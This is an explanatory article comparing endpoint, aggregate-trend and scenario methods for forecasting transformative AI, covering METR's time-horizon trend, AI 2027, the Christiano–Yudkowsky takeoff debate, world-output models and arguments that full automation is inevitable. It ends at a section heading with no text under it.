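# Detailed paths or aggregate trends: what matters more in forecasting transformative technology

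## Three ways to forecast a technology: endpoint, trend and path

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will be able to do and when. Its methods range from extending a line on a graph to writing a long, detailed story about future events. In the 2020s, much of the argument over these methods has been about artificial intelligence, especially transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters who accept the same facts about present AI models still disagree about which part of the future anyone can know now: where the technology will end up, how fast some measured quantity will change, or what will happen in what order.

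A forecast of when AI will take over software work needs a definition of "take over". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They call an AI that good an Automated Coder.

An *endpoint* forecast describes a state that a technology or society will reach, but leaves open the route and often the date. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make one, without a date, in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that AI agents that fully replace human workers will come because such agents will be worth far more than tools that merely assist. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can slow with barriers but not keep from reaching the valley floor.

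A second answer comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate continues, models will reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The forecast uses an *aggregate trend*, which is how one measured total or average changes over time, and *extrapolation*, which means extending a past trend forward by a stated rule.

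A forecast can also describe a *path*, the particular sequence of events, actors and dates by which a change comes about. A written account of one possible path is a *scenario*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that narrates, period by period, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research.

One of these forecasts can be right while another is wrong. Suppose task lengths stop growing in 2029 and a quite different design automates programming in 2045. Barnett and colleagues would be right about the endpoint, but both the curve and the story would be wrong. Or suppose models reach month-long tasks on schedule but companies keep their engineers, because much of the job lies outside anything the tasks measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who use the curve, admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which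 task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. If AI takes over coding in 2027, much as in the story, the seven-month curve will have been too slow. If governments then step in and keep human workers in most jobs for good, the story will have been right as far as it went, but the endpoint forecast will have been wrong.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's curve plots the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, not how long the AI takes, which is usually much less.

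Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. In one three-second task, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a task of about an hour, it writes a program to convert data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it rewrites a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. They used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, and estimated the length where timings were missing. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

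To turn successes and failures into one number, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, so a model with a 110-minute horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of perhaps 18 to 28 minutes.

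The extrapolation can be done by hand. A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes six and a half doublings. At the fitted doubling time of 207 days, that takes roughly three years and eight months, until the end of 2028. o3 was above the fitted line, so starting from the line instead gives a later date.

An AI with a month-long horizon would not necessarily be able to do a month of someone's job. The people METR timed started each task without prior context, like new hires, and in one comparison contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. The tasks are also better defined than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come with clear instructions, that a computer can score them, and that horizons in other fields may differ by orders of magnitude.

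Within software, the growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon together without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore need not mean steady progress in whatever makes tasks hard.

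The trend method also doesn't settle which quantity to extend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast a later milestone, AI that could replace a company's whole staff of human researchers. A linear extension of AI's research judgement gave dates around the third quarter of 2027. Extending *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, gave mid-2028.

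### Weather and climate

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz supplied much of the vocabulary for explaining why a forecaster might do well with a trend and badly with a detailed path. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, obeying the same laws, eventually develop into quite different weather. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) reported that small errors doubled every two to four days in the large computer models of the day. Better instruments would help only to a limited extent, because air movements too small to observe introduce errors of about a degree into the larger pattern within a day or so, and those errors then double too. Eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random. Lorenz put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

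Climate is the set of statistics of many such states over a long span, and Lorenz separated two kinds of prediction about it. Predictions of the first kind, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one, follow events in time order, as a daily weather forecast does on a shorter scale. Predictions of the second kind ignore the order and describe how the statistics would change if some outside condition changed, for example if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. A forecaster can make the second kind without knowing the weather on any particular day, but it is conditional, so it applies to the actual next century only when combined with a forecast that carbon dioxide will double.

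A scenario resembles a weather forecast. Someone who trusts a trend or an endpoint assumes that technology also has something like a climate. For such a forecast to work, the quantity has to sum over enough separate events that one laboratory's bad year, or one lucky idea, has little effect on the total. Outside conditions also have to govern the quantity, and the forecaster has to know how those conditions will change. For AI the obvious candidates are money, chips and researchers, so the forecast from METR's curve is conditional on these growing much as before.

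AI fits this part of the analogy less well than it used to. In Lorenz's example, the forecaster fixes the carbon dioxide level from outside, whereas AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that this was already making progress at the developer Anthropic 1.7 times as fast.

The system must also have only one possible climate. Lorenz called a system *transitive* if its long-run statistics are the same wherever it starts, and *intransitive* if two or more sets of statistics are possible and chance may decide which prevails. Intransitive systems show *path dependence*, meaning that their final state depends on early events. A third kind of system keeps one set of statistics for a very long time and then switches to another, as the Earth perhaps does between ice ages and the warm periods that separate them. Lorenz did not know which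 kind the Earth was. The third kind ought to worry anyone extending a technological trend, because during a long stable period it looks just like a transitive system.

One rough test of a pattern is to imagine history going slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still hold. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed this test in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and tried it on two cases. The economist Robin Hanson had used the dates of past upheavals, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, to predict the next. Those dates look fragile, since Europe might have lacked large coal reserves and industrialised later. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seemed much more robust, because they struggled to imagine a history in which industrial civilisation continued but the law failed, except one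 without free markets. The test depends on the tester's judgement of how history could have gone, which is not very reliable.

### Where scenarios fit among AI predictions

Armstrong and colleagues also sorted predictions about AI into four types. Timeline and outcome predictions give dates for milestones. Scenarios, in their usage, are conditional claims, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans claim that a given project would succeed if someone undertook it. The last type covers general statements about the field, including claims that something is impossible.

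METR's extended curve is a timeline prediction. The claim that full automation is inevitable predicts an outcome without a timeline, and is close to the general statements. *AI 2027* combines these types. Its milestones are dated, but if-then claims connect them, and the whole forecast is conditional. Its supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, assumes no great catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. If a government had halted frontier training in 2026, a reader could have learned very little from the dates about what came next.

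Armstrong and colleagues classified predictions by type and, separately, by the method behind them. Some forecasters use a causal model. Others extend a pattern, such as Moore's law, without knowing why it holds. Others take what the paper calls the outside view, grouping the case with similar ones and expecting it to behave likewise. The set of past cases or data series they draw on is the *reference class*. The remaining methods are philosophical argument and plain judgement, expert or otherwise. A long scenario usually mixes several of these methods, which makes it hard to tell which ones a reader who trusts the scenario is relying on.

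They did not count the imagined conversations in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book, as forecasts, writing that "a story is neither a prediction nor evidence for some particular future." A reader can still extract predictions from a story, such as how people would react to the machines in it. Kokotajlo and colleagues want their work to be treated as more than a story, since they name predictive accuracy as their goal. To judge its accuracy, a reader first has to extract the claims it makes.

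### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if predicted events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster may still lack skill. If half the events in a set occur, someone who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but has not identified which events are more likely.

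The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A real forecast shows the arithmetic. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised that to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. Those percentiles amount to two forecasts, an 80% chance of passing 15 hours and a 20% chance of passing 40. Suppose, to have a number to work with, that the year closes at 30 hours. Then:

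- passing 15 hours: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- passing 40 hours: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average is 0.04, which is very good. If growth had stopped at 12 hours, the 15-hour forecast would have scored 0.64 and the average would have been 0.34, which is worse than guessing.

There is no simple calculation for scoring a whole scenario. If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty hold is about 12%. Scored as a whole, it will very likely fail, even though about eighteen of its claims should come true. A vaguer scenario would be more likely to hold but less useful. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges this trade-off in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He says loose statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through events in detail even when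 the particular version is unlikely.

The alternative is to mark the claims one by one, but the score then depends heavily on who divides the forecast into claims. Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. The volunteers rated the statement true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and could not classify it in another 11%. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147, so the number of claims counted varied as well as the marks. Counting also gives a trivial claim the same weight as one on which the rest of the forecast depends, and if an early event is forecast wrongly, a string of later claims may fail as a result. An endpoint without a date cannot be scored until it arrives, because a defender can always reply that it hasn't happened yet.

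### Median and mode

Forecasts of a date bring a further trap. Suppose that early in 2026 a forecaster spreads the arrival of the Automated Coder over the years like this (the numbers are invented):

| Year of arrival | Probability | Chance it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 19% | 27% |
| 2028 | 15% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031 | 7% | 69% |
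| 2032 to 2040 | 18% | 87% |
| Later, or never | 13% | |

In this forecast, the *mode*, the single most likely year for an Automated Coder to arrive, is 2027. The *median*, the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2029. The forecaster thinks there is a 73% chance that there will be no Automated Coder by the end of 2027.

The two differ because the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late, which skews the distribution. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, adds that growth in computing power and in the human workforce will slow over time, which spreads the late dates out further.

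A scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the mode, the single most likely year, is a reasonable choice. Someone deciding how long there is to prepare needs the median and preferably the whole table. *AI 2027* used the mode. According to its launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. When the group later published new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old mode. That comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong, but concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

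## The case for relying on aggregate trends

Kurzweil (2006) said that particular outcomes in technology are hard to predict, but that he could give the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of sequencing one base pair of DNA in 2012, and probably be right. The cost of computing in 2010 depended on which chip designs worked and which companies survived, which Kurzweil did not claim to know. A forecast of the total can be accurate without that knowledge, because errors about the parts can cancel and another approach can replace one that fails.

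### Why errors cancel in a total

Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's progress in each of 25 lines of research, and each prediction typically misses by 50%. Some will be too high and others too low, so the average will miss by less. How much less depends on the correlation r between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

For N equal components, each with error variance s² (the average squared miss), the error variance of the average is:

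s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

The formula comes from multiplying each error by every error, including itself, and averaging the N² products. The N products of an error with itself average s², and the other N(N − 1) products, which involve two different errors, average rs².

If r is 0, the typical error for 25 components falls from 50% to 10%. If r is 0.3, the bracket is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.328, and the typical error is 50% times its square root, or about 29%, roughly the same as for three uncorrelated components. Even a million components would only reduce the error to 27%, because the bracket approaches r as N grows.

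Aggregation doesn't average out shocks that affect many components at once. A fire at one chip factory barely changes the world's supply of computing power, but a war over Taiwan would hit many manufacturers and their customers together. Similarly, an average of 25 AI benchmarks may provide much less evidence than 25 independent benchmarks would, because one better model can raise all the scores. These correlations are hard to estimate from a calm period because the shock that would reveal them hasn't happened yet.

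In an online discussion in September 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how far this reasoning applies to AI. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the law of large numbers was already at work in deep learning. He argued that each new change to model design mattered less than earlier ones had, so overall progress was becoming more predictable. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accepted that world output is predictable in this way. He agreed that it is the sum of an enormous number of small things, and that bottlenecks elsewhere in production keep an improvement in one component from raising the total very much.

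Yudkowsky, though, saw that as a reason not to watch world output. A total can be easy to predict because it barely responds to what the forecaster wants to know about, and he expected AI to have little effect on world output until some system could bypass the ordinary economy altogether.

### How technologies that level off can add up to steady growth

Cancelling errors can explain why a total stays close to its trend, but not why the trend should continue once the technology behind it reaches its limits. Most technologies follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a levelling off.

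Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepted that every way of building computers has a limit, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he thought computing power would keep growing, because a new method would take over as the old one neared its limit. People who buy computing power mostly want calculations, and don't much care what kind of device performs them.

A series of technologies that each level off can together produce exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and levels off at ten times the height of the one before. In each decade, the total then follows roughly the same curve as in the previous decade, multiplied by ten. Apart from some ripples, it grows exponentially, doubling about every three years. In general, if a successor arrives every T years with a ceiling c times as high, the total doubles every T × ln 2 / ln c years.

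Substitution keeps the doubling time roughly constant only if successors keep arriving at a similar rate and each raises the ceiling by a similar factor. If successors in the example came every twenty years instead of every ten, the doubling time would rise to six years. If each ceiling were higher by a fixed amount rather than a fixed multiple, the total would still rise, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

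Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers built over the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar kept rising through each change of technology. It also rose faster over time, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

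He explained the acceleration with two feedback loops. If knowledge of how to build computers, W, grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and computing power is proportional to W, then dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. But spending on computers was also growing exponentially, which makes the growth rate, k, rise over time.

Kurzweil's chart is good evidence that a trend can continue after the technology behind it is replaced. It is weaker evidence that this usually happens, because Kurzweil chose a field that had already replaced its underlying technology successfully four times. He would not have used computing to illustrate a law of accelerating returns if it had stalled with the vacuum tube.

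### Christiano's case for continuity

A forecaster may also trust trends because large changes usually follow smaller versions of themselves. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether this applies to AI "takeoff", the transition from merely useful AI to AI that transforms the world. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

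He argues that a slightly worse version of a machine normally comes first because it is easier to build, and that it would have almost as much effect. If an AI able to take over the world is worth a certain investment, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world. The world will therefore have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful system arrives.

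Christiano applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. He argued that years before any AI could make itself overwhelmingly capable in a day, an earlier one could do so in a month, and that earlier AI would already have become overwhelmingly capable. He thought one could in principle plot how long each new AI would need, and guessed that the time would halve every year. Human researchers might double AI's capabilities once a year for several years. AI would take over the work once it was about as fast as the researchers, and the next doublings would take six months, then three.

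The game of Go was an awkward case for relying on trends. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, before DeepMind's programs overtook the best human players. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about six years ahead of the trend, then redid the calculation and settled on ten, which he agreed was a lot more. He attributed the jump to how few people had been working on Go, which let a large laboratory find big improvements that nobody had looked for. He expected any AI capable of transforming the economy to attract far more money and competition, and therefore to improve in smaller jumps.

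Yudkowsky thought it was invalid to infer that a slightly worse machine would have a slightly smaller effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

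Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear pile, in which each round of a chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor. If that factor is 0.999, almost no neutrons are left after 10,000 rounds, but if it is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

This example is weaker evidence against Christiano's view than it seems. If each round multiplies the neutrons by 1.001, they take 693 rounds to double, and if it multiplies them by 1.1, they take about seven, so a pile that crosses the threshold gradually goes through a period of slow growth. The question is whether that period lasts long enough for anyone to notice and respond. Cotra described the disagreement similarly. At some point, the time an AI would need to transform itself without human help falls from infinite to finite. She suggested that Christiano expected this finite time to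 be long at first and then shrink, while Yudkowsky expected it to be short from the start.

A better objection is that Christiano's argument relies on investors knowing where to invest. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, a small project outside the main areas of transport spending. Someone might likewise put a billion dollars into the decisive approach to AI before anyone else had put in a hundred million, even if the field was spending trillions.

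Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had made Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Such a speedup looks like one of the intermediate stages Christiano expected. It is only mild evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he accepted that useful prototypes might come first but did not think they had to transform the economy before a much more powerful system appeared.

### What world output implies

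Even if all these arguments are right, a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend. World output is an obvious candidate because it is the broadest total. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of it going back two million years. He divided economic history into a few long periods, or modes, each with a steady growth rate much higher than the last. He tried both a sum of four exponential curves and a sequence of three, for hunting, farming and industry, in which each replaces the last either suddenly or gradually.

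| | Four curves added together | Three curves with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in each mode | 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years, 15 years | 224,000 years, 909 years, 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of the next mode | Between 0.05 and 4 years | Between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks |

The bottom row is based on the assumption that the next increase in speed will resemble an earlier one. The two versions fit the past about equally well, but the next doubling time could be four years under one and little more than a week under the other.

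Hanson preferred the three-curve version, although it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years and world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. The 6.3-year figure comes from treating the transition to industry as unfinished. In that version, industry had already gone through more doublings than either hunting or farming, so a forecaster who assumed that modes are of similar length would have expected the next one by 1996. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

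David Roodman, writing in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, replaced the separate modes with a single rule. The larger the economy, the faster it grows in percentage terms:

dY/dt = aY^(1 + b)

Here Y is world output and a and b are constants. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. For instance, if one doubling took 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings would take place within 40 years.

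Roodman added random shocks to the rule and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman knew infinite output was impossible, so he concluded only that the economy is unstable and might explode or collapse. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, apparently joking, had extended a similar curve for population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate of the world's population peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

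Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1700. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, and growth since 1990 was unexpectedly slow. The errors ran in the same direction for decades instead of scattering above and below the predictions, as independent errors would, so averaging does little to remove them.

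Holden Karnofsky noted in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that the same history could show either continuous acceleration or a series of distinct modes. On Hanson's reading, the steady growth of recent decades is normal and doesn't help much in predicting when the next mode will begin, while on Roodman's it is a departure from the trend.

Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives a reason growth might speed up again. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. If AI let capital do the work of people, standard growth models would typically predict explosive growth. But the forecast then depends on when AI will be able to do that work, which cannot be inferred from two million years of data on world output.

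### Which series to extend

Ege Erdil, one of the three people behind the claim that full automation is inevitable, said in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was no trend one could literally extend to find when it would happen. AI had automated only a very small share of the economy, and extrapolating from that share would put full automation centuries away, which Erdil did not believe.

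A slow start is compatible with almost any date for full automation, because much depends on the shape of the trend. Suppose AI did 1% of all work after ten years of progress (an invented figure). At that linear pace, it would take another 990 years to reach 100%. If its share doubled every year instead, it would take less than seven. In Davidson's model of AI progress, AI goes from doing 20% of jobs to all of them, weighted by economic value, in about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

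Forecasts also depend on whether progress is plotted against time or computing power. In the same interview, Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at the automation company Mechanize, counted the major abilities that AI had gained over the previous ten years, such as playing complex games and using language. AI had gained about one every three years, and about one for every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. If three more are needed, the first rate implies a wait of nine years, while the second implies a billionfold increase in computing power. Besiroglu thought the world could afford an increase of only a thousand to ten thousand times before the cost became a sizeable part of world output. This helps to explain why Erdil forecast that AI would be able to do all remote work by around 2045.

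A forecaster also has to say what level of the series counts as success. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power would match a human brain and extrapolated the falling cost of computers. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. As Christiano and colleagues discussed, a reader could take either date as the forecast for human-level AI. Cotra thought Moravec meant the later one, because many people would need cheap machines to experiment with. Yudkowsky complained that Moravec had predicted the hardware well but left out a second trend, progress in algorithms.

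Defenders of trends do have ways of choosing which trend to extrapolate. Kurzweil tracked calculations per dollar rather than transistors per chip because the broader measure also captures improvements in circuit design and continues when one kind of hardware replaces another. According to Cotra, Christiano measures how much hardware and software progress a given amount of effort has produced, then estimates how much effort will go in. This at least ties the forecast to a cause and shows what would change it, such as a fall in investment.

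In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) proposed using trends mainly for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. By Erdil's reconstruction, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that automation would cut their costs by around 15%. Erdil thought this reasonable for a somewhat better version of existing language models, but objected that it left out everything AI might learn to do in the meantime. He noted that a 2016 table of what AI could do had not mentioned programming, mathematics or answering questions.

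For abilities that AI lacks altogether, Erdil estimated how much computation it might take to find algorithms as good as the human brain's. He assumed a range from the total used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, up to 10⁴⁵, with each tenfold step equally likely to be enough. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen steps, giving a 20% chance of success, which he halved because the model might be wrong. He then said the true figure should be well above 10%, since using more computation to train and run a model could make up for worse algorithms. The only trend in this calculation is the growth in computation.

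Revenue is another trend to forecast from. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed why Erdil trusted AI companies' revenue more than scores in mathematics or programming. Revenue combines many uses of AI and weights them by what customers will pay. In 2023, Erdil had said the leading companies might take ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By the time of the podcast, he expected them to do so in 2028 or 2029, and this was one of the main reasons he had moved his forecasts earlier. Revenue is still an imperfect guide to usefulness because competition can keep a company's earnings well below the value of what it makes, as Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed.

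Someone can follow all of these rules and still choose a series after the fact because it fits. Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything", since people can always look back and find a line that matches what happened. Christiano proposed naming the quantity in advance and betting on it, and he invited Yudkowsky to pick any quantity. They had trouble finding one because Yudkowsky didn't object to extending most trends for another few years. He expected the break to come near the end, when it might be too late to collect on a bet. They eventually recorded different forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

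## The case that endpoints are easier to predict than paths

A forecaster who distrusts every trend line may still claim to know where a process will end. The usual illustration is chess. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of about 3,700, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is d points stronger should score on average

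E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. For a gap of 818 points E is about 0.99, so the best human player in history could expect about one point from a hundred games.

Predicting how Stockfish will win a chess game is much harder than predicting that it will win. Someone with a 50% chance of guessing each of its moves would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row. Someone who could reliably guess all of them could play as well as Stockfish.

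The result of a chess game is predictable because the program responds to whatever the opponent does and finds another way to win, whereas a total is predictable because errors about its parts partly cancel. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) notes that it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be one hour after setting out, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

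Both predictions depend on knowing the traveller's or the program's goal, and on no obstacle being too great to overcome. Even in chess, it can be hard to say how large a handicap superior skill will overcome. One person who played Stockfish with its queen removed lost only one game in ten, but a program designed to play without its queen easily beat a fairly strong amateur.

### What people will invent, and what they will adopt

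Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to technology as a whole. His *technological completion conjecture* is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. To predict a particular capability from it, a forecaster would argue as follows:

1. Scientific and technological development will not effectively stop.
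2. If it doesn't stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
3. Some possible technology could provide this capability.
4. Therefore, people will eventually gain it.

Bostrom's conjecture can hold even if nobody makes a particular capability a priority. He expects neglected capabilities to arrive by some indirect route, or to become so easy, as instruments and knowledge improve, that a tiny effort is enough. A government that wanted to prevent one forever would have to keep stopping attempts as they became easier to make.

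Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while continuing other research.

A forecaster also has to show that the technology is possible. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses simulations and established physical laws to work out how systems would behave if we could build them. Showing this is easier for AI that can do human work than for most imagined technologies, because human brains are physical systems that already do that work.

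The conjecture covers what people will be able to do, and Bostrom notes that they might never use a capability they gain. He also allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all.

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, offers a reason to expect that people will use some technologies whether or not they like them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he accepted the old saying that technology only opens a door, but added that military and economic competition forces people through it. His argument can be put like this:

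1. A technology gives groups that adopt it an economic or military advantage over groups that don't.
2. At least one group adopts it.
3. Other groups cannot avoid competing with that group forever.
4. Therefore, they will eventually adopt the technology or lose their resources to groups that have.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Japan did without modern weapons for about two centuries. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to learn everything it could about Western industry.

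Historians who study an invention closely tend to find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe compares them to scientists studying water. Some can explain ripples by wind and thrown stones, but they would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who noticed that the water was highest when the Moon was overhead just because that colleague couldn't say why. Dafoe proposes that competition causes the long-run patterns in history.

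But competition is stronger in some places than others. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot and that much more of the world now shares a culture. His theory is also hard to test on ordinary cases, because governments respond to the threat of competition long before anyone attacks them. A historian could attribute the same decision to fear of falling behind or to an ideology that glorifies military power. Japan is a useful case for Dafoe because the outside pressure on it was so obvious.

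### Full automation as an endpoint

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger claim than Bostrom. They hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", regardless of what anyone chooses now. Their case for full automation comes to this:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, and there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so people discover them in a largely fixed order, soon after they become possible.
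2. People cannot permanently prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no close substitute.
3. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that merely assists them.
4. Therefore, AI will eventually replace people in virtually all jobs.

Their evidence for the fixed order is largely inventions that several people made independently, but they also discuss GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe makes a similar point about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. The main ideas came early but couldn't be put to much use until computing became cheap, and if nobody had thought of them by then, some PhD student probably would have.

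Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to show why replacing people would beat assisting them. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be there. A robot that needs no help removes that limit, so a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once.

The conclusion doesn't need the fixed order, so a critic who shows that the order is flexible hasn't shown that the endpoint is flexible too. Suppose developers could just as easily have automated medicine before programming. Companies would still end up automating both, as long as replacing workers is far more profitable and nobody can stop it.

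### Easy and hard calls

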